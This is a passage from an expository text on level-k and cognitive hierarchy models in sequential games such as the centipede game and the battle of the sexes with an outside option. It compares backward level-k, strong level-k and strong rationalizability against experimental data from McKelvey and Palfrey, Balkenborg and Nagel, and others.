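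The problem is much harder to dismiss in these games than in the centipede game. In a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, about 44 percent of players are at level 2 or higher. If ties are broken at random, every player 1 above level 0 chooses Out in version I, so every player 2 at level 2 or higher is certain of Out and has no definite choice if player 1 goes in. Level 2 is also among the most common levels in the matrix-game experiments, so a theory with no prediction for such players leaves out a large share of the population.

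### The same problem in equilibrium theory

According to Lin and Palfrey, Rosenthal raised a logical objection to backward induction in his ten-node centipede game. It concerned what players should believe at points that play would never reach under backward induction. Reny's article was part of the same debate.

In the original four-node game, backward induction implies that player 2 would stop at node 2 because player 1 would stop at node 3. But player 2 can only be at node 2 if player 1 has already passed at node 1, which contradicts the backward-induction solution, so he may doubt that she will follow it at node 3. If he thinks she will pass again with probability above 1/7, he should pass. If player 1 foresees this, she should pass at node 1, since she can then stop at node 3 and receive 2.5 instead of 1. The argument for stopping at node 1 therefore assumes that player 2 would still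 expect player 1 to follow backward induction after she had deviated from it.

Theorists responded by making beliefs at unreached points part of the solution. In a *sequential equilibrium*, players must hold consistent beliefs at every information set and choose a best reply to them. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) describes this requirement as demanding. According to Battigalli, this and related concepts assume that a player attributes a complete plan to her opponent, treats any departure from it as a mistake, and expects him to follow the rest of the plan. Schipper and Zhou write that when a player who follows backward induction sees an unexpected move, she "shrugs her shoulders" and continues as if nothing had happened.

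Treating an unexpected move as a mistake is reasonable if mistakes are rare and unrelated to one another. In the four-node game, player 2 would then learn nothing from a single pass about what player 1 will do at node 3, and he should stop as long as the chance of another mistake is below 1/7. This reading is less convincing when unexpected moves accumulate. In a ten-node game, a player 2 who has reached node 8 has seen player 1 pass four times, and he would have to regard all four passes as separate mistakes. It seems more natural to conclude that she is playing by some other principle and will probably pass again.

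Unexpected moves are more common in level-k models than in equilibrium, because players are often wrong about one another, but level-k models also provide more ways to explain them. Equilibrium describes only one way to play, so a deviation has no explanation unless the theorist adds one, such as a mistake. A level-k player already knows how players at several lower levels would behave, and any of those levels might explain the move. Researchers have proposed three ways for her to respond: apply the same level of reasoning afresh at every node, assume the opponent is at the highest level below her own that fits his moves, or expect a mixture of levels from the start and update it by Bayes' rule.

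## What if players apply their level afresh at every node?

The simplest repair is **backward level-k**, in which a level-k player assumes at every node that her opponents will play like level k−1 from there to the end of the game, even if no level k−1 player would have let the game get that far. Schipper and Zhou gave the model its name and a general definition after others had used it for particular games.

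The definition builds up the levels one at a time:

1. Fix what a level-1 player expects at each of her information sets. Usually she expects her opponents to choose at random from there on.
2. A level-1 plan must be the best way to continue from every one of her information sets, including those that her own earlier moves rule out.
3. At each of her information sets, a level-k player is certain that her opponents' remaining choices are those of a level k−1 plan. Their earlier choices do not matter.
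4. A level-k plan must be the best way to continue from every information set, given those beliefs.

Unlike in the normal form, a player has a belief at every node where she might move, and she checks her plan against it.

### The surprised player in the centipede game

In the four-node centipede game, the definition gives these choices:

| Level | Player 1 at node 1 | Player 1 at node 3 | Player 2 at node 2 | Player 2 at node 4 |
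|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | stop |
| 2 | pass | stop | pass | stop |
| 3 | pass | stop | stop | stop |
| 4 and above | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The level-5 player 2 is still certain that he faces a level-4 player 1, who stops at node 1. If she passes, he does not try to explain it. He expects her to stop at node 3, as a level-4 player 1 would, so he stops immediately for 1.75 because waiting would give him 1.5. This removes both the tie that left him without a prediction and the cycle in which level-6 players behaved like beginners.

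In the table, a level-k player makes the backward-induction choice at any of the last k nodes where she moves, so her level measures how far back from the end of the game she reasons.

### Entering at level 3

Backward level-k has more effect in version I of the battle of the sexes with an outside option. There player 1 can take a sure 3, or go in and hope for 5. With the payoffs used earlier, the choices are:

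| Level | Player 1 at the start | Player 1 after In | Player 2 after In |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out | B | S |
| 2 | Out | S | B |
| 3 | In | B | S |

A level-1 player 1 stays out, but her plan must still include a choice for after going in. Her best choice there against a random opponent is B. Although a level-1 player 1 never goes in, a level-2 player 2 therefore expects her to choose B if she does, so he chooses B too. A level-3 player 1 expects this reply and goes in. If her opponent is in fact level 2, both choose B and she gets 5. Under the normal form, the level-2 player 2 had no definite choice.

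Schipper and Zhou list B for player 2 at level 3 as well, so in their account two level-3 players also coordinate on B. This appears to be a mistake. Player 2 would choose B at level 3 only if a level-2 player 1 planned B after going in, but she expects player 2 to choose S, and her best reply to S is S. In their table for version II, which has the same battle of the sexes after In, she plans S. With the mistake corrected, the choices after In alternate from one level to the next.

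Forward induction also leads player 1 to enter and then choose B, but the players here do not use it. The level-2 player 2 would expect player 1 to choose B even if she had given up nothing by entering. An experimenter who sees subjects enter and coordinate on B therefore cannot conclude that they inferred anything from the first move.

### Where people stop in centipede games

Most of the evidence on backward level-k comes from the centipede experiment that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published in 1992. The pot started at 50 cents and doubled with every pass. Whoever stopped took 80 percent of it, and the other player got the rest. The game had either four or six moves, and in the six-move version the pot reached 32 dollars if nobody stopped. The subjects were students at Caltech and Pasadena Community College. They played move by move, kept the same role for up to ten rounds, and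 met a new opponent each time.

In the first round, not one of the 29 pairs in either version stopped at node 1. Ho and Su (2010), in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, report where the games ended over all rounds:

| Game and subjects | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 | Nobody stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves, Caltech | 6% | 43% | 28% | 14% | – | – | 9% |
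| Four moves, Pasadena | 8% | 31% | 42% | 16% | – | – | 3% |
| Six moves, Caltech | 2% | 9% | 39% | 28% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Six moves, Pasadena | 0% | 5% | 9% | 44% | 28% | 12% | 2% |

Most games ended somewhere in the middle. Ho and Su also wanted to explain *limited induction*, their term for players' tendency to depart more from backward induction in longer games, and *time unraveling*, their term for players' tendency to stop earlier as they repeat the game.

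The evidence for time unraveling is clear. In the four-move game, 28 percent of first-round games had ended by node 2, compared with 58 percent in the last round. The evidence for limited induction is weaker. Ho and Su measure the departure from backward induction by the share of nodes at which players pass, counting every node after the end of a game as a stop. Among the Pasadena students, this share rises from 44 percent in the four-move game to 57 percent in the six-move game, but among the Caltech students it is 44 percent in both.

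### Learning between games but not within them

Ho and Su's model starts from a hierarchy of rules. Level 0 passes at every node. Level 1 passes until the last node and stops there, level 2 stops at either of the last two nodes, and so on until the rule coincides with backward induction. (Schipper and Zhou describe the published version as starting from random choice instead. In McKelvey and Palfrey's games, both starting points lead to the same choices from level 1 upwards.)

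In the standard model, a player's level is a limit on her reasoning. Ho and Su's players can use any rule in the hierarchy, and they choose the one that pays best given their beliefs about others. Before the first round, each player guesses a single level for her opponents and plays one level higher. The guesses follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so nobody actually plays level 0. A player gives her first guess a weight of β, as if she had already met β opponents of that kind. After each round, she adds one to the count for the rule her latest opponent used. Her belief that the next opponent will use rule k is then

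$$B_k(t) = \frac{N_k(t)}{N_0(t)+N_1(t)+\dots+N_S(t)},$$

where N_k(t) is the count for rule k after t rounds and S is the number of nodes.

Suppose a player 1 in the four-move game initially guesses that her opponent is level 0. At node 3, she can stop for 1.60. If she passes, she gets 6.40 from a level-0 opponent, who never stops, and 0.80 from one who stops at node 4. Passing is better if she thinks the chance of a level-0 opponent is above 1/7. Nobody plays level 0, so the probability she gives it falls to β/(β + t) after t rounds, which is below 1/7 once t exceeds 6β. She then moves up to level 2. Once all the level-1 players have moved up, level-2 players begin to meet too few level-1 opponents and move up too. Ho and Su prove that everyone ends up at backward induction, but each step takes about seven times as long as the one before. With β = 1, level 1 disappears after about 6 rounds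 and level 2 only after 48.

The model has two special cases. If λ is infinite, everyone plays backward induction from the start. If β is infinite, nobody learns, so it becomes an ordinary level-k model that stays the same from round to round. Ho and Su fitted the full model and both special cases to McKelvey and Palfrey's data, allowing some share of outcomes to be pure error. They compared the models by log-likelihood, where values closer to zero mean a better fit.

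| | Caltech | Pasadena |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated λ | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| Estimated β | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| Share of outcomes that are pure error | 29% | 8% |
| Log-likelihood, full model | −305.8 | −514.7 |
| Log-likelihood, no learning | −312.3 | −514.7 |
| Log-likelihood, backward induction | −357.1 | −646.5 |

In both groups, the levels account for most of the improvement in fit over backward induction, which is large even without learning. Learning improves the fit only for Caltech, where the estimate of β implies that all level-1 players move up after two rounds. For Pasadena, the estimate implies that nobody changes rule in ten rounds. Even for Caltech, the model is too rigid. After round 2, it rules out any game that reaches the last node, but 19 percent of the four-move games did so, which helps to explain the high error rate.

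The same draft applies the model to a repeated prisoner's dilemma and to a game in which a chain store faces a series of possible competitors, with a different level-0 rule for each game. Level 0 always passes in the centipede game, copies the opponent's last move in the prisoner's dilemma, and fights every competitor when it plays the chain store. Ho and Su took these rules from earlier papers to avoid tailoring them to the data, but a free choice of level 0 makes any level-k model much easier to fit. Schipper and Zhou prove that every choice that survives unlimited reasoning about rational opponents is a level-1 choice for some level-0 behavior. The published version, *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (Ho and Su, 2013), tests the model better by applying it to two bargaining experiments, where it also captures the departures from backward induction.

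### Three kinds of level 0

Kawagoe and Takizawa avoided learning altogether by using only the first round of each experiment, and they treated the choice of level 0 as something the data should settle. Their draft compares three candidates:

- a level-0 player who always passes,
- one who tosses a coin at each node,
- one who picks a reduced strategy at random.

They tested these on their own experiment, run in June 2009 at two Japanese universities. One treatment used McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move game, in which the pot (the "pie") grows. The other used a six-move game from a 1996 experiment by Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey. In that game the pie stays the same size but its division becomes more unequal with every pass, so a fair-minded player has the same reason to stop immediately as a selfish one. Each subject played one game first as a table of reduced strategies and then as a tree,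 without learning the first result before playing the second.

On the tree, 57 percent of games with the growing pie ended at node 5 and 2 percent at node 1, while 77 percent of games with the constant pie ended at node 1 or node 2. Kawagoe and Takizawa found no significant difference between the tree and the table in either treatment. This is weak evidence that the form makes no difference, because the same subjects had played the table version a few minutes earlier and may have repeated their choices.

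The model in which level-0 players always pass fitted the growing-pie data as well as the two models with random level-0 players did, but it fitted the constant-pie data badly, where passing does not help anyone on average. The two random models came within about one log-likelihood unit of each other in both treatments. Kawagoe and Takizawa preferred random choice among reduced strategies, but a gap that small is weak evidence for it.

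They then compared their level-k model with an agent quantal response equilibrium, in which players at every node make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, and take one another's mistakes into account. One version of the equilibrium model also includes altruists who always pass.

| Game (first play only) | Quantal response | Quantal response with altruists | Level-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and Palfrey, six moves | −57.7 | −53.0 | −47.2 |
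| Kawagoe and Takizawa, growing pie | −91.9 | −80.2 | −56.6 |
| Kawagoe and Takizawa, constant pie | −57.3 | −56.4 | −56.5 |

Across seven earlier data sets, level-k fitted best in six. (One of the six, McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game, deserves less weight. The draft has a level-2 player 2 stop at node 2 for 0.80, though he would get 3.20 by waiting for an opponent who he thinks always passes.)

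The comparison also favors level-k because the draft uses raw log-likelihoods, even though level-k has four free parameters, compared with one for quantal response and two for the version with altruists. A common correction subtracts one from the log-likelihood for each parameter. With it, level-k keeps a clear lead in the two-player games with a growing pie but no longer leads when the pie is constant. Similarly, Kawagoe and Takizawa report in the published version that level-k generally does better with a growing pie, and that quantal response with altruists does better with a constant one.

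### Adding mistakes

Kawagoe and Takizawa's level-k players also make mistakes. A player chooses each strategy i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\eta u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta u_j}},$$

where u_i is the payoff she expects from it and η measures how closely she attends to payoffs. Mistakes of this kind repair the model. If every level sometimes errs, every node is reachable, no move has probability zero, and Bayes' rule always gives an answer.

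The answer depends on the kind of mistake, however. In the four-node game, the level-5 player 2 sees a supposed level-4 player 1 pass at node 1. Passing gives him a higher expected payoff than taking if the chance that she will pass again at node 3 is above 1/7.

Suppose she makes mistakes when she picks her plan. She expects him to stop at node 2, so stopping at node 3 and never stopping are both worth 0.75 to her, compared with 1 for stopping immediately. The two mistaken plans are equally likely, however rare mistakes are. After seeing her pass, he should expect her to pass again with probability 1/2, so he should pass.

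Now suppose she makes a separate mistake at each node. At node 3, she chooses between 2.5 for stopping and 2.25 for passing, so she passes with probability 1/(1 + e^{0.25η}). This is below 1/7 once η exceeds about 7.2, and he should then stop. So even when mistakes are extremely rare, he passes under one error model and stops under the other. As separate mistakes at each node become rarer, the predictions approach those of backward level-k.

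Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo compared quantal response and level-k as ways to settle beliefs after unexpected moves. Their experiment used a sequential game that has several equilibria even under strict requirements on off-path beliefs. Quantal response converges to one of these equilibria as mistakes vanish, and level-k converges to the same one as k grows, but their predictions differ before they reach it. The experiment varied the incentive to join, one of the moves in the game. According to the data record for *On the beliefs off the path*, this changes what quantal response predicts before it converges but does not affect the level-k strategies.

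In the published version of *On the beliefs off the path*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2014) found that subjects followed the level-k route. They moved from level 1 to level 2 and then to equilibrium, and fell back to level 1 after seeing an opponent depart from equilibrium. The estimated long-run mixture was 3 percent at level 0, 17 percent at level 1, 38 percent at level 2 and 43 percent at equilibrium. Their 2010 draft of the same title reached a more mixed conclusion. Subjects followed the quantal-response route when they repeated much the same game, but level-k tended to dominate when their experience also covered fairly new situations. The result seems to depend on how the analysis treats learning.

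### Ignoring what has just happened

The main objection to backward level-k is that its players ignore the evidence in an opponent's earlier moves, however often those moves surprise them. This seems especially odd in Ho and Su's version, where players do treat an opponent's behavior as evidence once the round is over. Schipper and Zhou also cite experiments in which people's choices depend on how sophisticated they think their opponents are, so people seem to care about the information that backward level-k has them ignore.

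Ho and Su defend their assumption in two ways. First, an opponent who stops earlier than expected ends the game, so there is nothing left to decide. This is true, but it does not cover an opponent who passes unexpectedly. For that case, they argue that a surprised player 2 who updated his beliefs would pass more often, which generally goes against the data. This can hardly be settled with these data, because their Caltech estimates imply that fewer than 5 percent of players start out expecting a level-4 opponent or higher, so a pass at node 1 of the four-move game surprises very few people. This supports treating the assumption as a harmless approximation in centipede games, but not in the outside-option games, where the surprise arises at level 2.

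A better reply is that people do learn too little from unexpected moves. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, tested this with choices simple enough to make any mistake obvious. They had 225 people choose one of two boxes and then one of the two sums of money in it. Choosing the box without the largest sum counted as an off-path move. Another 225 people earned money for accurately predicting these choices, including what someone would do after choosing the worse box.

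People chose the worse box 5.7 percent of the time. When they faced only the two sums, people took the smaller one 2.4 percent of the time. After choosing the worse box, they did so more than 10 percentage points more often, but predictors expected an increase of only 4.3 points. The researchers estimate that predictors used about one ninth of the information in the off-path move. More than one in eight predictors always gave the worse box a probability of zero. They expected no more mistakes after it than after the better box, much as backward level-k assumes.

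Most predictors revised their beliefs in the right direction, which backward level-k does not allow. They were predicting choices between sums of money, not the moves of an opponent who was reasoning about them. The unexpected moves were informative, because the people who made them were more prone to mistakes in general. A player who ignores such a move may be realistic, but she will predict her opponent's next choice less accurately than one who considers what kind of player would have made it.

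## What if players credit opponents with the highest level that fits?

An unexpected move usually has several possible explanations. In the four-node centipede game, player 1 might pass at node 1 if he is at level 0, 1, 2 or 3, and these levels would not all play the same way afterwards. Schipper and Zhou propose that the surprised player attributes the move to the highest level below her own that could have made it. They call this model **strong level-k**.

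The idea comes from Battigalli's 1996 *best-rationalization principle*, under which a player should explain her opponents' moves by the highest degree of strategic sophistication consistent with them. In its defense, Schipper and Zhou argue that a player who dismisses every odd move as a mistake can learn little from her opponent's play. As in the standard model, a strong level-k player is certain at any moment that her opponent has a particular level, but she can change her mind about which one.

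### A belief for every information set

As in backward level-k, a player has a belief at every information set where she might move. Together these beliefs form her **belief system**, and in strong level-k they have to meet two conditions:

- The belief at an information set gives probability 1 to opponents' strategies that allow play to get there.
- Between one information set and a later one, the player revises her belief by Bayes' rule whenever the rule gives an answer.

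After a move to which she gave probability zero, the rule gives no answer, and the definition of the levels has to fill the gap. Write β(h) for a player's belief at information set h, and β¹(h) for the belief that a level-1 player holds there, usually that opponents choose at random. The definition then builds up the levels one at a time:

1. A level-1 player holds the beliefs β¹ throughout. Her level-1 strategies are those that are the best way to continue from every information set that the strategy itself allows play to reach.
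2. At each information set h, a level-k player looks for the highest lower level that could have brought play there:

$$m(h) = \max\{\ell : 1 \le \ell < k \text{ and some level-}\ell \text{ strategies of the opponents reach } h\}.$$

3. If there is such a level, β(h) gives probability 1 to the opponents' level-m(h) strategies. If there is none, β(h) = β¹(h).
4. Her level-k strategies are those that are the best way to continue from every information set they allow play to reach, for some belief system that satisfies step 3.

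The fallback in step 3 amounts to level 0. If no reasoning player would have made the move, the player assumes her opponent is choosing at random. Schipper and Zhou consider this fallback harmless when the level-1 belief has *full support*, meaning it gives every strategy of the opponents positive probability, as a belief in random play does.

A player's choices can understate her own level. Once she has decided that her opponent is at level 1, she replies as a level-2 player would, however deeply she can reason. When she has several opponents, the definition assigns them all the same level, so if one of them makes a move that only a level-1 player would make, she treats the others as level 1 too, even if their own moves fit a higher level.

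### The surprised player infers level 3

Players at levels 1 to 4 play the four-node centipede game as they do in the normal form. When a level-5 player 2 sees player 1 pass at node 1, he knows she is not level 4. Level 3 is the highest level that fits, and a level-3 player 1 would stop at node 3, so player 2 stops at node 2.

A level-6 player 1 expects this and stops at node 1, so the six-level cycle of the normal form disappears. Backward level-k also has player 2 stop at node 2, but he still expects a level-4 opponent there. The two models differ only in their predictions about nodes that a player's own plan never reaches, so we cannot tell them apart by watching people play this game.

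Player 2 draws a definite conclusion, but it would often be wrong, because he assumes the highest level that fits even when a lower one is more likely. If levels follow the Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, only about 15 percent of the player 1s who pass at node 1 are at level 3. About 47 percent of those who pass at node 1 would pass again at node 3, far above the 1/7 needed to make passing at node 2 worthwhile. Player 2 would earn 2.33 on average by passing at node 2 and stopping at node 4.

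### One payoff and three predictions

The outside-option games show more of the rule's effects. After In, the players again get 5 and 1 if both choose B, 1 and 5 if both choose S, and nothing otherwise.

In version I, Out pays 3, and a level-1 player 1 stays out. If she entered, a level-2 player 2 had no definite choice in the normal form, but now he has one. No level-1 player would have entered, and level 1 is the only level he can check, so he falls back on level 0. He expects her to choose between B and S at random, and picks S. A level-2 player 1 foresees S and stays out, since entering would give her at most 1. The same argument applies at every higher level, because no reasoning player 1 ever enters and player 2 never finds a better explanation than chance. (Backward level-k has player 1 enter at level 3.)

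In version II, Out pays only 2. A level-1 player 1 enters and chooses B, but a level-2 player 1 stays out. A level-3 player 2 therefore doesn't expect player 1 to enter. If she does, this time he can explain it, because she could be at level 1, so he expects B and chooses it too. A level-3 player 1 expects B from her level-2 opponent and enters. From level 3 up, both players choose B.

If the outside payoff is lower still, say 0.5, even the worse of the two agreements beats staying out. Schipper and Zhou call this version III. Every player 1 above level 0 then enters, and nobody is ever surprised:

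| Level | Version I (Out pays 3) | Version II (Out pays 2) | Version III (Out pays 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out; S | In, then B; S | In, then B; S |
| 2 | Out; S | Out; B | In, then S; B |
| 3 | Out; S | In, then B; B | In, then B; S |
| 4 | Out; S | In, then B; B | In, then S; B |

(Player 1's choice comes first in each cell.) In version III the choices alternate without end, and two players at the same level always fail to coordinate. Strong level-k removes the cycle in the centipede game, where an undefined belief caused it, but it cannot remove a cycle in the best replies themselves, as in the story of Holmes and Moriarty.

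The switch between versions I and II happens when Out pays 2.5, which is what a level-1 player 1 expects from entering. If Out pays 2.51, she stays out at every level. If it pays 2.49, she enters at every level from 3 up, and both players choose B. The outcome changes because player 2 interprets entry differently depending on whether a level-1 player 1 would enter.

This is awkward for experiments, because an experimenter controls the money subjects receive but not how much they value it. Suppose a risk-averse player 1 values a sum of money x at √x. A coin flip between 5 and nothing is then worth as much to her as a sure 1.25, so she stays out even when Out pays only 2. If her opponents assume this, the model's prediction for version II changes to the one it makes for version I. A small change in the level-0 assumption can have the same effect, since entering pays 5p on average against an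 opponent who chooses B with probability p. Schipper and Zhou acknowledge that the lack of robustness is a problem. They also see it as a source of tests, because treating payoffs as utilities gives a sharp prediction of what should happen when the outside payoff crosses the threshold.

### Fewer outcomes than the normal form allows

Schipper and Zhou compare their strong level-k model with level-k reasoning in the normal form, assuming that level-1 players' beliefs have full support and agree between the tree and the table. They prove that the two models select the same strategies at level 1. At every higher level, they prove that the normal-form model allows every outcome that strong level-k allows, so using the tree can only narrow the predictions.

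In Version I, if ties are left open, the normal-form model allows a level-3 player 1 either to enter or to stay out, while strong level-k rules out entering. If the modeller breaks ties at random, the normal-form model also predicts Out, so strong level-k no longer narrows the prediction.

### Reasoning without a level-0 player

The best-rationalization principle was part of game theory before anyone combined it with levels. David Pearce proposed the older solution concept in 1984, and game theorists now call it **strong rationalizability** or extensive-form rationalizability. It has no level-0 player and no fixed starting belief. It works by elimination:

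1. Keep every strategy that is a best way to continue, at each information set it reaches, for at least one belief system.
2. In each later round, consider only belief systems that satisfy the earlier rounds' restrictions. Where opponents' surviving strategies can reach an information set, the player must also be certain there that her opponents are using them. Keep the strategies that are best for some such belief system.
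3. Repeat until nothing more drops out.

In version I, round 1 removes In followed by S, which pays at most 1 when Out pays 3. It does not remove In followed by B, which is rational if player 1 is optimistic enough that player 2 will choose B. In round 2, player 2 concludes that anyone who enters will choose B, so he chooses B. In round 3, player 1 anticipates this and enters. This standard forward-induction argument also works in version II, where the outside payoff of 2 is still more than 1, so strong rationalizability gives the same prediction on both sides of the 2.5 threshold.

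In version I, strong level-k leads to Out and strong rationalizability leads to entry, and from the third round on neither prediction contains the other. This is unexpected because in the normal form a level-k choice always survives k rounds of ordinary rationalizability, the version of the elimination procedure for simultaneous games. Fixing the level-1 belief only narrows the possibilities in the normal form, but in a tree it also changes what the players can infer. In both models player 2 looks for the most sophisticated explanation for entry, though under strong level-k he has fewer explanations to choose from. The only level-1 player 1 in that model believes that her opponent chooses at random, and she stays out. The model has no optimistic level-1 player who enters in the hope of B, so player 2 has to attribute entry to someone who does not reason at all.

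Schipper and Zhou construct another game in which raising one of player 2's payoffs from 2 to 3 changes which rival concept strong level-k agrees with. When the payoff is 2, strong level-k agrees with the repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies (those that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats). When the payoff is 3, it agrees with strong rationalizability. The change in payoff does not affect the predictions of either rival concept.

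### Why not simply restrict the beliefs?

An earlier concept, **strong Δ-rationalizability**, combines strong rationalizability with assumptions about what players believe. The modeller first chooses a set Δ (delta) of permitted belief systems. Elimination then proceeds as in strong rationalizability, except that players' beliefs must belong to Δ in every round. If Δ contains all belief systems, the result is ordinary strong rationalizability. Strong level-k might seem to be the case where Δ contains only the belief that opponents choose at random.

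That case has no solution in most games. In version III, round 1 leaves In followed by B for player 1 and S for player 2. In round 2, player 1 must be certain that player 2 will choose S and also believe that he chooses B and S with equal probability. No belief meets both requirements, so no strategy survives. The same conflict arises with any full-support restriction once elimination removes a strategy to which the restriction gives positive probability.

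Schipper and Zhou show that repairing this takes two changes. The restriction must apply only in round 1, and eliminated strategies must be allowed to return. With the first change alone, player 1 can still choose only In followed by B, even though she knows that her opponent will choose S. With both changes, the result is strong level-k. The set of possible choices then no longer shrinks from round to round, which is why the model can cycle. Schipper and Zhou expect this to make it hard, in some games, to derive the model from explicit assumptions about what players know and believe. They also admit that the comparison is unfair to Δ-rationalizability, which was not designed for uniform beliefs.

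*Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) also avoids the contradiction, at least in simultaneous games, by treating a player's level as a private characteristic that other players have beliefs about. The restriction is then that a player expects random play from a level-0 opponent and is certain that her own opponent is one level below her. These beliefs can hold in every round of reasoning, because expecting random play from level 0 does not conflict with expecting best replies from level 1. With enough rounds, the procedure reproduces the standard level-k predictions exactly. The paper treats the cognitive hierarchy model in the same way, but it covers only simultaneous games, so its results do not provide a foundation for strong level-k.

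### Three experiments with an outside option

Schipper and Zhou tested the models against play in three earlier experiments. They compared models that differ in only one respect, so that a difference in fit might show how common a particular ability or belief is. They did not try to find the model that fits best overall.

#### An outside option on the threshold

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, ran several versions of the game with 21 groups of students. The students alternated between the two roles for 22 periods and played anonymous partners from their own group. Play differed significantly between the first 11 periods and the last 11, and the published figures cover only the last 11. Schipper and Zhou used those figures because they could not fully make sense of the raw data after thirty years.

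In the version they chose, player 1s entered and went for their preferred agreement in 78 percent of cases and stayed out in 20 percent. Player 2s gave way to the entrant in 92 percent of cases. At level 3, the two models differ about player 2. In the normal-form model, he is certain that player 1 stays out, so the model allows either choice and fits 100 percent of the data. In strong level-k, he infers that an entrant is at level 1 and gives way, which fits 92 percent. Schipper and Zhou conclude that forward induction is missing in only 8 percent of player 2s.

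The data do not support so precise a figure. A model that permits both choices fits any data, so its 100 percent fit is not evidence for it. In both models, a level-2 player 2 also gives way without revising a belief, because he expects a level-1 opponent who enters to choose B. The 92 percent therefore includes players who made the inference, players who did not need it, and players who had learned during the first half of the session what entrants usually do.

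Strong level-k's forward-induction prediction also requires a level-1 player 1 to enter at least sometimes, but according to Schipper and Zhou's solutions, she is indifferent between entering and staying out. If she were even slightly risk-averse, she would always stay out. Strong level-k would then predict Out at every level, whereas 78 percent of player 1s entered.

Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for forward induction. They thought that giving only player 1 an option also singled her out, which made her preferred agreement the obvious one to coordinate on. On that account, player 2 gives way without reasoning about why player 1 entered.

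#### Nine and three, or six each

Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, report an experiment from 1989 and 1990 with 154 students at the University of Bonn's laboratory. Player 1 could take an outside option that paid 7 to her and 4 to player 2. If she entered, both players chose simultaneously between an equal split of 6 each and an unequal split of 9 for her and 3 for him, and they got nothing if they disagreed. In about half the rounds, picked at random, there was no outside option and they played only the splitting game. Subjects kept the same role for 50 rounds, changed partners each round, and then played five more rounds in which they submitted complete strategies.

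Strong level-k predicts that player 1 stays out at every level, because staying out gives her 7 and claiming the 9 gives her only 4.5 on average against a random opponent. If she enters anyway, player 2 assumes she is choosing at random and picks the equal split. Strong rationalizability predicts that she enters and gets the 9. Nobody would give up 7 for a 6, so player 2 should infer that she is after the 9 and let her have it.

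Player 1s stayed out 88 percent of the time, and fewer than 2 percent of games with that option ended in the unequal split. By Balkenborg and Nagel's count, 82 percent of player 2s chose the equal split and 18 percent gave way, so strong level-k matches most choices in both roles. Schipper and Zhou instead report that 43 percent of player 2s chose the equal split and 57 percent the unequal one, and they infer that random play poorly describes what player 2s expect. Those percentages are actually for the player 1s who entered. Schipper and Zhou also report that 2 percent of player 1s entered and claimed the 9, but about 7 percent did, and 2 percent is roughly the share who got it.

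Player 2s were right not to give way, because doing so earns more only if an entrant claims the 9 with probability above 2/3, and 57 percent of entrants claimed it. Player 1s were right to stay out, since claiming the 9 would have earned them about 1.6 on average instead of 7. After 50 rounds, good choices like these may reflect experience more than any rule of inference. In the first round, half of all games ended in something other than the outside option or, where there was none, the equal split. After round 15, that share never exceeded 13.5 percent.

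In the rounds without an outside option, where the splitting game is the same, 4 percent of player 2s chose the unequal split, compared with 18 percent after player 1 had given up her 7. So the forgone option did change what some player 2s expected, in the direction of forward induction, though the difference is not significant in the eight sessions that shared a single design. The same rounds are also evidence against the assumption that players start by expecting random play. A level-1 player 1 would claim the 9, which is worth 4.5 to her on average against random play, compared with 3 for the equal split, but only 11 percent did so and 86 percent of games ended in the equal split. Balkenborg and Nagel note that expecting random play would explain why player 1s stay out in their own experiment, but not why forward induction succeeds in a similar game where neither agreement is obviously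 fair. They conclude that fairness matters too.

#### Asking players what they were thinking

The third experiment is from Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), *Forward induction*. Its 230 participants repeatedly played a game with the same best-reply structure as version I and could switch roles between repetitions. Player 1s learned nothing about what player 2s did, and player 2s learned only whether player 1 had entered. This limited feedback makes the experiment a better test of how people play without experience, although Schipper and Zhou pooled treatments that differed in the number of repetitions and in incentives.

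The table shows the share of choices that fit each model at level 3 or in round 3. The counts for Balkenborg and Nagel's experiment are theirs. In the first experiment, the two models make the same prediction at that level.

| Experiment | Player 1: strong level-k | Player 1: strong rationalizability | Player 2: strong level-k | Player 2: strong rationalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 78% | 78% | 92% | 92% |
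| Balkenborg and Nagel | 88% | 7% | 82% | 18% |
| Evdokimov and Rustichini | 62% | 36% | 22% | 78% |

Schipper and Zhou suggest that random expectations suit player 1, who knows nothing about her opponent when she moves, but not player 2, who has just seen her move. They thought two experiments supported this, but with the corrected figures, only the one by Evdokimov and Rustichini does. In that experiment, 78 percent of player 2s made a choice that strong level-k with random level-0 players does not allow at any level, which is strong evidence against that model.

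That figure alone does not show that player 2s were using forward induction, since a level-2 player in backward level-k makes the same choice without inferring anything from the entry. The participants' own explanations are better evidence. Evdokimov and Rustichini collected detailed reports of their reasoning, which were not part of the reanalysis, and many showed an excellent understanding of forward induction. They also found that such reports were more closely associated with forward-induction behavior than reports that fitted the idea of a first-mover advantage. Asking people to explain themselves may have led some to reason more than they otherwise would.

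Most player 1s did not anticipate how their opponents would respond. With the payoffs of version I, entering earns 3.9 on average against player 2s who give way 78 percent of the time, while staying out earns 3. The 62 percent who stayed out had no feedback that would have let them learn this.

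## What if players expect a mix of levels and update by Bayes' rule?

A strong level-k player is always certain of her opponent's level, so she needs a special rule for when a move proves her wrong. Lin and Palfrey's **dynamic cognitive hierarchy (DCH)** model removes that certainty instead. In DCH, a player expects a mixture of all the levels below her own, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, and updates the mixture by Bayes' rule whenever an opponent moves.

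### Solving the model from the lowest level up

A level-k player starts with the cognitive hierarchy belief g_k(h), which rescales the true shares f(h) of the levels below her own. Lin and Palfrey then solve the game one level at a time:

1. A level-0 player chooses among the available moves with equal probability at every information set.
2. A level-1 player is certain that her opponents are at level 0. No move can change her mind, and at every information set she chooses the best way to continue against random play.
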